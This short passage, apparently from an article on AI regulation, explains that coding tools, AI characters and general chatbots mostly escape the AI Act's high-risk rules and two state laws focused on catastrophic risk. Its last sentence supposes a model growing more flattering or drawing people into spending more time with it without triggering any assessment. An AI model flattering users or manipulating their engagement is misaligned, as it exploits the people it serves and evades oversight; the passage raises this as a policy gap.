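Many of the products that learn fastest from users fall outside the strictest rules. Cursor's coding tools, Meta's AI characters and general-purpose chatbots are usually not high-risk under the AI Act, and the two state laws focus on catastrophic risks. A model could become more flattering or encourage people to spend more time with it without triggering any of the assessments described here.
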